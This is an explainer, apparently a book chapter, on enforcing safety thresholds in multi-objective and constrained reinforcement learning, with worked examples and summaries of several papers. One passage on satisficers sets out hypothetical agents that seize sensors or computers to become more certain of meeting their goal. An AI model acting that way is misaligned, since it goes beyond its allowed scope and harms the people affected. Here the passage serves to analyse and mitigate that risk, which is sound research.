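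The bonus also means that, in general, the penalty does not have the same solutions as the original constrained problem, although Hazra and colleagues state that it does for a large enough $\eta$. For example, if one policy earns 12 with average damage of exactly 4 and another earns 11 with average damage of 3, the first is better under a plain limit of 4. With $\eta = 20$ and $\alpha = 1$, the bonus raises the second to 23.6 while the first stays at 12, and increasing $\eta$ widens the gap.

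They partly concede the point, since the error bound in their second theorem includes a term for the bonus, and they note that the design can reduce the achievable reward. The extra caution may be useful during training, when estimates are noisy and a policy close to the limit can easily cross it. But a user who asked for the highest earnings within 4 units of damage may get a policy that earns less and keeps damage at 3. A penalty that is zero below the limit avoids this distortion, and the theory of constrained problems covers its exact form.

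## Applying the threshold as a utility transform

A designer can leave the reward as a plain measurement and apply the safety threshold afterwards, through a utility function. The designer then has to choose the function's shape and whether it acts on each step, each run or the average over many runs.

### Daily and monthly limits on the same work

Mertens and colleagues compared the three levels in a small scheduling problem. A company has three workers who handle toxic substances and three tasks to fill each day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity, reduced according to the worker's skill, plus random noise. Without the noise, the doses are as follows.

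| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (most skilled) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (least skilled) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The limit is about 25 for a day's dose and about 400 for a month's total. Each worker's score falls gradually along an S-shaped curve, from near 1 well below the limit to one half at the limit and nearly 0 well above it. The utility function adds up the three workers' scores.

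An obvious schedule gives the most skilled worker the hardest task every day. The daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all within the daily limit of 25, but the first worker's monthly total is 525, which exceeds the monthly limit. Rotating the tasks would lower this total, but only the first worker can do task 1 without exceeding the daily limit, so any schedule that respects the daily limit breaks the monthly one.

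No rotation can quite meet the monthly limit of 400 per worker, even if it is the only limit. The workers absorb 25%, 40% and 80% of a task's toxicity, so they can take on tasks with toxicity of at most 1,600, 1,000 and 500 respectively, or 3,100 altogether. The three tasks produce 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. The most even rotation gives each worker about 406.

Mertens and colleagues trained an agent for each criterion, using a different learning algorithm for each and three random seeds. The agent with the daily utility (RSR) kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The agent with the utility applied to each month's totals (ESR) rotated the workers so that all three ended near 400, and exceeded the daily dose limit on some days. The agent with the utility applied to the average month (SER) rotated the first two workers to keep them under 400 and left much of the dangerous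 work to the third. A fourth agent, which maximised the product of all three utilities, gave the third worker the hardest task even more often.

The text is inconsistent about the RSR agent. It first describes the agent as averse to switching, then groups it with "switching policies" that keep the employees safe. The first description fits the numbers better, since the fixed schedule has the highest daily utility. But that schedule does not keep everyone safe, because the first worker far exceeds the monthly limit.

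The comparison between ESR and SER also needs some caution. The following scores come from the published settings, without noise.

| Schedule | Monthly totals (workers 1, 2, 3) | Highest daily dose | Monthly utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matched to task | 525, 300, 240 | 17.5 | 1.92 |
| Even rotation | about 406 each | 28 or more | 1.40 |
| Worker 3 always on task 1 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 56 | 1.98 |

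Without noise, every month under a fixed schedule is the same, so ESR and SER score it equally. Both score sacrificing the third worker higher than an even rotation, and the noise looks too small to reverse such a large gap. The ESR agent's gentler schedule may therefore come from its learning algorithm rather than from the criterion. The fourth agent probably had a similar problem. On the product of the three utilities, matching skill to task scores 10.9, while always giving the third worker the hardest task scores 7.9.

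Mertens and colleagues presented the experiment at a workshop and describe it as an illustrative proof of concept. It serves that purpose by showing how a schedule can pass a daily limit but fail a monthly one. They suggest that such combinations of requirements are common. In radiotherapy, for example, each session must spare the surrounding organs, while the total dose must be enough to kill the tumour.

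The third worker is sacrificed because the utility function adds up the workers' scores, so two good scores can make up for one terrible score. This is a simpler cause than the choice of level. A designer who wants to protect everyone could instead judge each schedule by the worst-off worker's score. The even rotation would then score highest at 0.47, compared with 0.08 for the matched schedule and practically 0 for the schedule that sacrifices the third worker.

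### A hard step at the limit

Suppose the designer has settled on the total of each run. The simplest transform is the step from the first section, which deducts a fixed amount $K$ from the task return of any run with more than 4 units of damage. The expected utilities are $14-K$ for Rough, $12-0.1K$ for Gamble and 10 for Careful. Rough is best when $K$ is below about 2.2, Gamble is best from there up to 20, and Careful is best above 20, as before.

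The switching points follow a general rule. A riskier policy wins as long as

$$K < \frac{\text{extra task return}}{\text{extra probability of a breach}}.$$

If Gamble's accident happened in one run in a thousand instead of one in ten, $K$ would have to exceed 2,000 before Careful scored higher than Gamble. The designer therefore still has to choose a penalty size after moving the limit out of the reward. The deduction now depends on the run's total, which is better for harms that build up, but enough reward can still outweigh it.

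Sometimes $K$ has a natural value. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that has contracted to deliver a certain amount and pays a penalty $p$ if it falls short. The utility of a run is the value of what the company mined, minus $p+h$ if it breaks the contract, where $h$ is the estimated cost to its reputation. The contract fixes $p$, but the managers may have no reliable figure for $h$, so Vamplew and colleagues would show them the best policy for each of several values of $h$.

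Because the deduction is the same for every breach, a hard step suits a contract with a flat penalty but is a poor description of most injuries. The designer can replace the step with a slope that charges $k$ for each unit above the limit:

$$u_k(X,D) = X - k\,\max(0,\,D-4).$$

Rough exceeds the limit by 11 units in every run. Gamble exceeds it by 26 in one run in ten, an average of 2.6 per run. Rough now wins when $k$ is below about 0.24, Gamble wins from there up to about 0.77, and Careful wins above that. The slope makes the penalty depend on the size of the accident, but the designer still has to choose $k$.

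### Putting the threshold first

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) avoids this number because it never trades safety against earnings. It compares two policies on safety first, and on the task only if they are equally safe. "Lexicographic" refers to the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies after clipping each prioritised objective at its threshold, so that anything better than the threshold counts as equal to it. For a limit of 4 units of damage, this replaces $D$ with $\max(D,4)$. The policy with the lower clipped damage ranks higher. If two policies tie exactly, which would be rare without the threshold, the one with the higher task return ranks higher.

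The level still makes a difference, as the running example shows.

| Policy | Task return | Clipped mean damage | Mean of each run's clipped damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Gamble | 12 | **4** | 6.6 |
| Careful | 10 | 4 | **4** |

If the designer averages the damage before clipping it, Gamble's average of 3 becomes 4. Gamble then ties with Careful on damage and wins because it earns more. If the designer instead clips the damage of each run before averaging, Gamble's accident raises its average to $0.9\times 4+0.1\times 30=6.6$. Careful then wins, without anyone choosing $K$.

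TLO gives the safety threshold absolute priority, which few users would endorse in every case. A policy with 4.01 units of damage and earnings of 1,000 loses to a policy with 4 units and no earnings. A designer using TLO should therefore be sure that the threshold marks the point beyond which nothing can make up for the harm.

TLO still selects a policy when none meets the threshold. Suppose the limit falls to 3. Clipping each run at 3 gives averages of 15, 5.7 and 4, so TLO selects Careful, which has the smallest excess, regardless of its reward. A constrained problem with the same limit would have no solution. The designer may welcome a fallback, but somebody has to check separately whether the selected policy meets the limit.

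The strict priority can also make an agent sensitive to small errors in what it has learned. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested several selection rules based on lexicographic ordering and report a previously unnoticed problem with noisy value estimates. Such a problem could arise if two actions each lead to 4 units of damage, but the agent estimates 4 for one and 4.02 for the other. TLO will then reject the second action, however much better it is for the task.

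### Replacing the threshold with a curve

One alternative is a utility function without a threshold that gets steeper as the harm grows. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas propose several such functions in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They argue that a designer may not know a suitable threshold in advance, and that a gradual change in priority may fit people's values better than a sudden one. They also argue that with dozens of thresholded objectives, nearly every action would count as harmful for some objective, so the agent might do nothing most of the time.

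Their most successful function is SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It treats gains and losses differently:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0,\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The agent applies $f$ to each objective and adds up the results. Each additional unit of gain adds less than the one before, while each additional unit of loss subtracts about 2.7 times as much as the one before. Damage is a negative number, so 4 units of damage have a value of $1-e^4$, or about −54.

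On the run totals of the example, SFELLA gives Careful the best score by a wide margin, about −51. Rough scores about −3 million, and Gamble scores about −1 trillion because the exponential magnifies its accident of 30. If an engineer instead records damage in units a hundred times larger, the accident counts as 0.3. Rough then becomes the best policy, with a score of 2.55 against 2.53 for Gamble and 2.36 for Careful, even though only the unit of measurement has changed.

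Using a smooth curve therefore still requires deciding how much harm is too much. In SFELLA, that decision lies in the scale of the inputs, where a user is less likely to notice it than in a stated limit of 4. Smith and colleagues allow for a scaling factor on each objective, but in their experiments they left the factors at 1 and varied the rewards instead.

### Threshold and curve in four small worlds

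Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with TLO in four grid worlds from the 2021 paper on low-impact agents. In each world the agent receives a task reward and a safety reward, and the experimenters judge it by a separate score that it never sees.

In the two bottle worlds, the agent carries bottles from one end of a corridor to the other. It can hold two at once, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one. A dropped bottle either breaks or stays on the floor, where the agent can pick it up again. The hidden score falls by 50 points for every bottle left behind. In Doors, the quickest route leads through doors that the agent should close behind it. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a longer route that moves the box to a place from which it can be moved back.

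In the full set of tests, each agent trained for 5,000 runs, with 100 repetitions. The average hidden scores with the original rewards were as follows.

| World | TLO, while learning | SFELLA, while learning | TLO, after training | SFELLA, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.8 | 6.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.1 | 28.0 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 3.9 | 4.4 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
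| Sokoban | 10.8 | −10.3 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

In the first three worlds, the curve helped the agent make fewer mistakes while learning but did not improve its final policy. The difference was largest in the world with breakable bottles, where the TLO agent's task performance stalled at around run 2,000 in some repetitions and caught up only at around run 4,000. This is probably because a TLO agent below its safety threshold is mostly indifferent to the task, whereas the SFELLA agent always gave some weight to delivery. While the TLO agent was still exploring, every way of delivering the bottles carried too great a risk of dropping one, so it preferred not to finish.

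Making fewer mistakes during learning matters much more if the agent learns in the real world, where each broken bottle is a loss, than if it learns in a simulator and only the final policy is deployed.

SFELLA failed in Sokoban, with an average hidden score of 4.4. The safe route scores 40 and the corner scores −4, so if every repetition ended with one of these two scores, the agent found the safe route only about one time in five. A plain sum of the two objectives, with no transform, scored −4, so SFELLA barely improved on it.

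The failure seems to come from the scale of the rewards. The experimenters repeated the tests with either the task reward or the safety reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. When they multiplied the safety reward by 10, SFELLA reached the full 40 points in Sokoban. When they multiplied it by 0.01, every agent pushed the box into the corner, including TLO, whose threshold no longer fitted the rewards.

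The experimenters expected SFELLA, the smooth function, to cope better than TLO with changes in the safety reward, but it did better during learning in only about a third of the sixteen cases and worse in two. SFELLA coped well with changes in the task reward, beating TLO at every scale in the breakable-bottle world. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because TLO started with a threshold tuned to the original rewards and SFELLA had no tuning.

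A further test supports the idea that smoothness helps learning. Rounding the inputs to SFELLA turned its curve into a staircase, and coarser steps generally made it perform worse, especially with the breakable bottles. With unbreakable bottles, coarser steps in the safety objective slightly improved performance, so a staircase can help if its steps happen to be in the right places.

How the transform treats gains also matters. In another small world, agents had to balance food, drink and gold. One agent used an older function, $-e^{-x}$, which has an upper bound and so gives large gains almost no value. When a visit to the gold brought 16 times as much as a visit to the food, this agent spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps at the gold, while the SFELLA agent spent 258 there but ended up with slightly less food and drink. A user who cares only about avoiding shortages might prefer the older function.

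### What the transform acted on

In these experiments, the transform acted on the agent's estimated action values, the $Q$ of the previous section. Smith and colleagues point out that the same functions could act on each step's reward, but they did not test this.

The difference matters for safety because an action value is already an average over possible outcomes. From the start of a run, the agent would estimate 3 units of damage for Gamble and 4 for Careful. Applying SFELLA to these estimates gives about −19 for Gamble ($1-e^3$) and −54 for Careful ($1-e^4$), so the agent prefers Gamble. The 30-unit accident is averaged with milder outcomes before SFELLA can magnify it. If SFELLA were applied to each step's reward or to each run's total instead, Gamble would be by far the worst policy.

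The results therefore show how the functions work on expected values, which is close to the SER criterion, but not whether SFELLA or TLO can keep individual runs within a limit.

### Agents that never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu found a more serious failure when an agent applies TLO to its action values. Their example is a small maze with a goal and some bad tiles. Reaching the goal takes priority over avoiding the bad tiles. It brings a reward of, say, 1, which is also the threshold.

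Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal reachable has a value of 1 for the main objective. These moves all meet the threshold, so the agent chooses among them by considering only the bad tiles. It can wander on safe tiles forever, because the goal stays reachable and the agent has no reason to go there now.

Discounting produces the opposite failure. With $\gamma=0.9$, a move into the goal is worth 1, but a move that leaves the agent one step short of it is worth only 0.9, which is below the threshold. Before the final move, the agent therefore optimizes only for reaching the goal quickly, and walks across the bad tiles if they lie on the shortest path. A lower threshold would help only in some places, because the value of the best move changes with the distance to the goal.

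A secondary objective that favours finishing early would push an undiscounted agent towards the goal. Tercan and Prabhu think earlier researchers missed the problem because their standard test included such an objective, a time penalty.

They also recall an earlier finding, more directly relevant to damage limits, that TLO on action values fails when rewards for the prioritised objective accumulate during the run, because the agent does not count what it has already received. Suppose an agent with a damage limit of 4 has already done 3 units and could do either 1 more or 3 more. Both figures are below 4, so both actions look acceptable. If the second earns more, the agent takes it and ends the run with 6 units of damage.

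Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead of learning action values. Their algorithm first works on the most important objective still below its threshold. It calculates the policy change that would improve this objective fastest, then modifies that change so that it should not harm any objective ranked above it. The designer can choose a safety margin for this modification, since even a change that looks harmless can do some harm if the step is too large.

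The newer method can solve maze tasks that the older one could not solve at all, but it does not succeed in every training attempt. When the priority was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 attempts produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of runs. When the priority was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did. A designer would therefore still have to test each trained agent before relying on it.

### Lexicographic methods with convergence proofs

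*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) offers stronger guarantees for a simpler problem, in which there is no threshold above which the first objective stops mattering. The agents maximise the first objective, then the second among the policies that remain, and so on.

One family of algorithms from Skalse and colleagues learns a separate action value for each objective. In every state, the agent keeps only the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance of the best, and chooses among these by task value. Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of different actions, which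 is generally not known beforehand.

They give a weaker guarantee for tolerances that do not meet this condition. For the two most important objectives, the eventual loss is at most the tolerance divided by $1-\gamma$. With a tolerance of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 1 unit of return, so small local concessions on safety can add up over a long run.

Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly, maintaining performance on the more important objectives while it improves the rest. It inherits the convergence guarantees of the ordinary algorithm it builds on. For both families, the guarantees apply to the policy at the end of training, and Skalse and colleagues state that the agent may behave unsafely while it learns.

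Without a threshold, the strict order can be far too cautious. If the first objective is to minimise expected damage, Gamble beats Careful because its expected damage is 3 rather than 4, and a policy that never starts work beats both with 0. A designer can restore the limit by having the first objective count only damage above 4, and Careful then wins because it never exceeds 4. But the agent then has to keep a running total of its damage, as in every run-level method.

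Skalse and colleagues see an advantage in not having to set a limit, because a designer may want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing what level of safety the environment allows. Such a designer might choose a limit so strict that no policy could meet it, or so lax that it would permit avoidable harm.

They compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained problems, with ten training runs in each of three environments. On a task with a cart that should stay inside a safe region, their value-based agent earned the most reward of the agents that learned to be fairly safe. In a large grid with unsafe squares, the same agent was the safest but earned no reward. Their two policy-based agents were about as safe there as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward.

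The third environment was a road junction with dense traffic. No agent learned to avoid collisions, and all crashed about as often as a random agent. The lexicographic agents still improved at reaching their destination, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. That seems the wrong term for a real car, because an agent that cannot cross safely should probably not cross. A lexicographic order only ranks the objectives, so the designer has to add a separate rule if poor safety should stop the task.

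### Aiming for a target

So far the agent has always had a second objective to turn to once safety was good enough. Vamplew and colleagues also consider an agent with only one objective. Suppose it gathers a resource that others need too, and should stop when it has enough. A utility function that flattens out but never stops rising won't make it stop, because gathering more still increases its utility slightly.

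They suggest a function that falls again after a satisfactory amount $\omega$:

$$u_\omega = -\,\Big|\,\omega-\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|.$$

With $\omega=10$, a return of 10 has a utility of 0, and returns of 8 and 12 both have a utility of −2. The designer could build something similar into the reward, but a separate $\omega$ makes it easier to compare different targets after training.

For a target, too, the score depends on whether the utility is applied to the average return (SER) or to each run's return (ESR). If an agent gathers nothing in half of its runs and 20 units in the other half, its average equals the target of 10. This policy has a perfect score under SER, but it scores −10 under ESR because it misses the target by 10 in every run.

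The target also has to refer to the right quantity. In the running example, a target of 10 on task returns selects Careful, 12 selects Gamble and 14 selects Rough. Careful also does the least harm in its worst run, but that is not why it is selected, since damage does not appear in the function.

Vamplew and colleagues present the target as a way to build satisficing agents, which settle for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. Critics object that an agent with a target is still a maximiser, because it maximises closeness to the target. Suppose it has gathered 10 units but believes there is a 10% chance that it has miscounted by one, so its expected utility is −0.1. If it could cut that chance to 1% by taking control of more sensors, its expected utility would rise to −0.01. The utility function includes no penalty for the disruption this would cause.

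The worry has the same form as a well-known example that the 2021 paper by Vamplew and colleagues takes from Stephen Omohundro. An agent with the harmless goal of winning at chess might try to seize other computers to play slightly better. A target limits how much of the rewarded thing the agent seeks, but not what the agent will do to become more certain of getting it.

Replacing the point with a range, say 9 to 11, helps only partly. A miscount of one no longer matters, but the agent can still raise its probability of ending up in the range, say from 99% to 99.9%. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any policy above some expected utility, has no reason to take extreme measures for that gain, but it has no reason to avoid them either, because the most extreme policy also passes. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI risk, has raised this kind of objection to satisficers.

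One reply is to limit how hard the agent selects. Jessica Taylor's proposed quantiliser starts from a source of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as those human operators would suggest. It ranks them by utility and picks one at random from the top share $q$. Suppose that one plan in a thousand has a disastrous side effect and $q$ is 10%. Even if all the disastrous plans are in the top tenth, they make up only one in a hundred of the plans there. In general, the risk is at most $1/q$ times the risk in the original source, whereas a maximiser might pick a disastrous plan every time. The drawbacks are that the agent no longer reliably picks the best plan, and that the bound gives little protection if the source itself is risky.

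Another reply is to include side effects in the utility function. The 2021 paper gives the agent a second objective that penalises unnecessary changes to its surroundings, such as taking control of extra sensors. This works only for effects that the impact measure detects. The paper also notes that the possible damage is much greater when an agent isn't confined to a limited set of actions in a narrow domain. A warehouse robot that can only drive and lift has few ways to harm other people in pursuit of certainty, so a target on each run's total may be enough of a precaution against its gathering too much.

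## Training an agent under a utility transform

An agent can keep a run's total damage within a limit only if it accounts for the damage it has already done. With a limit of 4 units, an action that does 3 units of damage is acceptable at the start of a run but not once the agent has done 3.

### Why ordinary value estimates fail

The equation for $Q^*$ given earlier, known as the Bellman equation, leaves out past rewards because they add the same amount to every option and so cannot change which one is best.

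A linear utility function preserves this property, but a threshold does not. In *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization*, van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues (2024) write the problem as an inequality. Leaving out the averages, it is

$$u(\text{past}+\text{future}) \neq u(\text{past}) + u(\text{future}).$$

For example, 3 past units and 3 future units each stay within a limit of 4, but together they exceed it.

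Other non-linear functions have the same effect. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which the utility is the product of two reward totals. An agent can choose between a future that adds (1, 1) to the totals and one that adds (10, 0). If the agent has collected nothing yet, the products are 1 and 0, so the first is better. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second is better.

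They also describe a taxi with three time slots left that should serve one passenger in each of two neighbourhoods. It takes a ride within the first neighbourhood, drives to the second, and takes a ride there. The taxi is in the same neighbourhood at the start of the first two slots but has to act differently each time, which a policy based only on location cannot reliably do.

### Turning the transform into payments

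The remedy is to add the damage accumulated so far, $y$, to the agent's state and reward each step with the change in utility, $u(y_{\text{new}}) - u(y_{\text{old}})$. For example, suppose $u$ is 0 up to a total of 4 and −30 above it. If three steps cause damage of 2, 1 and 3, the total rises to 2, 3 and then 6, so the rewards are 0, 0 and −30.

| Step | Damage | Total before | Total after | Payment |
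|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −30 |

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel when we add the payments up, because each step subtracts the utility that the previous step added. Only the last and first terms remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[u(y_{t+1})-u(y_t)\big] = u(\text{return}) - u(0).$$

Since $u(0)$ is the same for every run, it does not affect which policy is best. The task reward $x$ needs no memory here, because the utility function simply adds it, so the agent receives it at each step as before. When each action has one certain outcome, the Bellman equation holds again in the form

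$$Q^*(s,y,a) = x(s,a) + u(y') - u(y) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',y',a'),$$

where $y'$ is the new total. With random outcomes, the right-hand side becomes an average.

Peng and colleagues prove a similar equation for vector rewards, except that the agent receives the whole utility at the end of the run. Both versions give the same total, but an agent that receives utility at each step can tell which step broke the limit. Their equation also includes the number of steps left. An agent with 2 units of damage left before the limit can use both in the last step, but may need to ration them if four steps remain.

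For a fixed threshold on each run's total, a utility transform and a reward with memory are therefore the same objective, because every policy gets the same score under both, apart from the constant $u(0)$. They differ only in practice. The reward with memory works with almost any learning algorithm, while the separate transform makes it easier to rescore recorded runs under another threshold. A designer who uses the reward with memory should record the damage separately to make such rescoring easier.

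The memory can be small. If damage comes in whole units and $u$ is flat above the limit, the agent needs only six values of $y$: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and "over". A task with 1,000 states becomes one with at most 6,000.

### What further harm costs after a breach

If a fourth step in the run above did another 30 units of damage, the utility would stay at −30, so the agent would receive zero for that step. Once the agent has exceeded the limit, it has no reason to avoid further harm and will cause more if that earns any extra reward.

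If harm beyond the limit should still matter, the utility function has to keep falling there. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) penalize the agent for all the damage so far when it crosses the limit, and then for each further unit. The total penalty is $\lambda D$ for a run that exceeds the limit and zero for any other run. This is the rule above with $u(y) = -\lambda y$ beyond the limit.

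*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tracks the remaining budget instead of the accumulated damage. With a limit of 4 and damage of 2, 1 and 3, the budget falls from 4 to 2, then 1, then −2. Once it is negative, a fixed penalty $n$ replaces the task reward at every later step.

The charges for these methods are as follows, if a fourth step does 2 more units of damage.

| Charge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
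|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat deduction of 30 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 5 per unit above the limit | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 5 per unit of all damage, once over the limit | 0 | 0 | −30 | −10 |
| Fixed cost at every step with a negative budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | $-n$ |

The last row starts one step late because the published formula uses the budget as it stood before each action. This does not matter in the theory, where runs never end, but a program for finite runs has to check the budget after each action or it will miss a breach in the final step.

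The fixed penalty also gives the agent no reason to limit the damage after a breach, or even to continue the task, because every action then incurs the same penalty $n$. An early breach leads to a larger total penalty than a late one because more steps follow it, so an agent that cannot avoid a breach has a reason to postpone it. Under the rule of Jiang and colleagues, the amount of damage matters but the timing of the breach does not.

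### How large the charge has to be

An infinite penalty would rule out every policy that can exceed the safety budget. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy has a finite cost under such a penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one and performs the task as well as any other policy that does so. Implementations must use a finite penalty $n$, which only approximates this result. A larger $n$ improves the approximation, but very large values can disrupt training.

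Sootla and colleagues tested this on a simulated double pendulum with a damage budget of 40. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high damage. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more such runs, and more runs with unusual task results. They attribute this to numerical difficulties, since the task costs per step lay between 0 and 1. In their other double-pendulum experiments, they set $n$ to 200.

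Jiang and colleagues calculate sufficient values of $\lambda$ for different kinds of limit. If at most a share $\alpha$ of runs may exceed the limit $c$, it is enough that

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\text{best return without a limit} - \text{best return under a strict limit}}{\alpha\, c}.$$

In the running example, these returns are 14 for Rough and 10 for Careful. For a share of 5% and a limit of 4, the bound on $\lambda$ is $4/(0.05\times4)=20$. The scores are $14-15\lambda$ for Rough, $12-3\lambda$ for Gamble and 10 for Careful, so Careful is best once $\lambda$ exceeds two thirds, which is one thirtieth of the bound.

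A sufficient charge can also make the agent needlessly cautious. If 10% of runs may exceed the limit, Gamble is acceptable and earns more than Careful. But the bound is now 10, and at $\lambda = 10$ the agent chooses Careful. It would choose Gamble only for $\lambda$ between one sixth and two thirds. The theorem guarantees that the chosen policy meets the limit, but not that it is the best policy that does.

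Their bound for a limit on average damage is infinite here because it divides by the gap between the limit and the highest average damage that runs within the limit can contribute. That gap is zero because Careful uses exactly 4 units in every run.

Jiang and colleagues also show that applying the same penalty to every breach leads to the best policy for some limit on the breach probability. But the designer can set that probability only through the penalty, and still has to search for the value that gives a breach probability of 5%, as with the penalties discussed earlier.

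One algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training. If none of the recent runs has exceeded the limit, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.95, down to a fixed minimum. Otherwise, $\lambda$ stays the same. Lowering $\lambda$ makes an overcautious agent bolder, but the rule cannot raise $\lambda$ if it falls too low, so the designer has to choose the minimum carefully.

### How well agents stayed within the budget

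The clearest test of the remaining-budget method used a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright while avoiding an unsafe angle. Sootla and colleagues added the memory and the charge to three standard algorithms, trained each with five random seeds, and tested each policy on 100 runs. All of these runs stayed within the damage budget of 30, while some runs of the versions that limited only average damage exceeded it.

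Sootla and colleagues describe the policies as safe with probability one, but a finite number of test runs cannot prove this. Even 500 independent runs without a breach are compatible with a breach rate of about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. A designer who needs at most one breach in a million runs would need far more test runs or a mathematical guarantee for the trained policy.

The double pendulum showed that a limit on average damage can go wrong even when the physics is deterministic. The methods with this limit favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so damage balanced out on average but varied widely between runs. The agent with a remaining budget performed best overall.

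Removing the budget from the agent's state while keeping the charge made the agent too cautious on the double pendulum. It did much less damage than the limit allowed and performed the task worse, probably because it could not tell how much budget remained. Removing this memory made little difference on the single pendulum. Every test run there started from nearly the same position, so the budget ran down in much the same way each time, which can hide the need for memory.

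Results were more mixed in Safety Gym, where the agents observed 46 or 56 quantities. A few runs still exceeded the limit. Most runs earned as much reward as those under a method that limited average damage, but a few did so badly at the task that they lowered the average reward. The methods that limited average damage earned more reward overall but exceeded the limit fairly regularly.

Since the budget is the starting value of the memory, a user can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained at those budgets, though some runs exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance. These methods don't protect against the agent exceeding its budget during training, a problem Sootla and colleagues leave open.

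### Tasks that never end

In a task without an end, the designer usually limits the average harm per step. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) give the agent a running total $z$ of how far its harm has exceeded this limit. The total rises when a step does more harm than the limit and falls when it does less.

After each step, the agent receives the task reward plus $\Phi(z_{\text{old}})-\Phi(z_{\text{new}})$. This is the payment rule from above with $u=-\Phi$. The function $\Phi$, called a Huber potential, starts as a curve and continues as a straight line:

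$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } z\le 0,\\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & \text{if } 0<z\le W,\\ \Lambda(z-W/2) & \text{if } z>W.\end{cases}$$

$W$ sets where the curve stops getting steeper, and $\Lambda$ is its steepest slope. With $W=100$ and $\Lambda=4$, the first unit of excess adds 0.02 to the penalty. At a count of 50, another unit adds about 2, and above 100 each unit adds 4. If the count falls again, the penalty decreases by the corresponding amount.

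The utility function's limited slope keeps each reward within a fixed range, which the proof requires. An infinite penalty or a curve that kept getting steeper would not keep it in that range. The reward function also stays the same throughout training, whereas methods that adjust a multiplier keep changing it.

Even with the memory, this is not a strict limit. An agent that has done little harm so far has room for a large accident, so a policy like Gamble can still pass.

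Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the total excess harm and the reward lost compared with the best permitted policy grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore about doubles the bound on total excess harm and halves the bound per step. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that the reward and harm functions are known. The designer must also know by how much some policy could stay below the harm limit.

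The algorithm was tested on a small task in ten runs of 32,000 steps each. It lost less reward and caused less excess harm than an earlier method that used a multiplier. Two other methods accumulated excess harm in proportion to the number of steps, so their average harm per step did not approach the limit.

### What the memory costs in computation

The guarantee requires a very fine-grained count of past harm. Under the settings in the proof, this count can take up to about $4T^{3/2}$ values for a task of $T$ steps, or 23 million for 32,000 steps. The number of operations grows with $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the computation by nearly six.

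Peng and colleagues study how much computation it takes to find a good policy for finite tasks with several objectives. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, so their program stores only the accumulated rewards, rounded down to a grid. For a fixed number of objectives and a smooth utility function, they prove that it finds an approximately optimal policy in pseudopolynomial time, so the computation grows as a power of quantities such as the run's length rather than exponentially.

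The number of possible combinations of totals still grows quickly with the number of objectives. With 50 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a grid spacing of 0.1, each objective's total reward has about 500 possible values. For each state and number of remaining steps, two objectives give about 250,000 combinations and three give about 125 million.

A hard threshold does not meet Peng and colleagues' smoothness condition, because a tiny change in damage can change the utility by 30. They note that the program can still run, but the proof no longer covers the result. Rounding down is particularly risky for damage. If a program recorded damage in whole units and rounded down after every step, five steps of 0.9 would be recorded as zero, even though the actual total of 4.5 exceeded the limit. Rounding up is safer for damage but may make the agent too cautious. Without discounting, damage that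 comes in whole units already fits a grid with a spacing of 1, so it needs no rounding.

### Averages that mislead the agent

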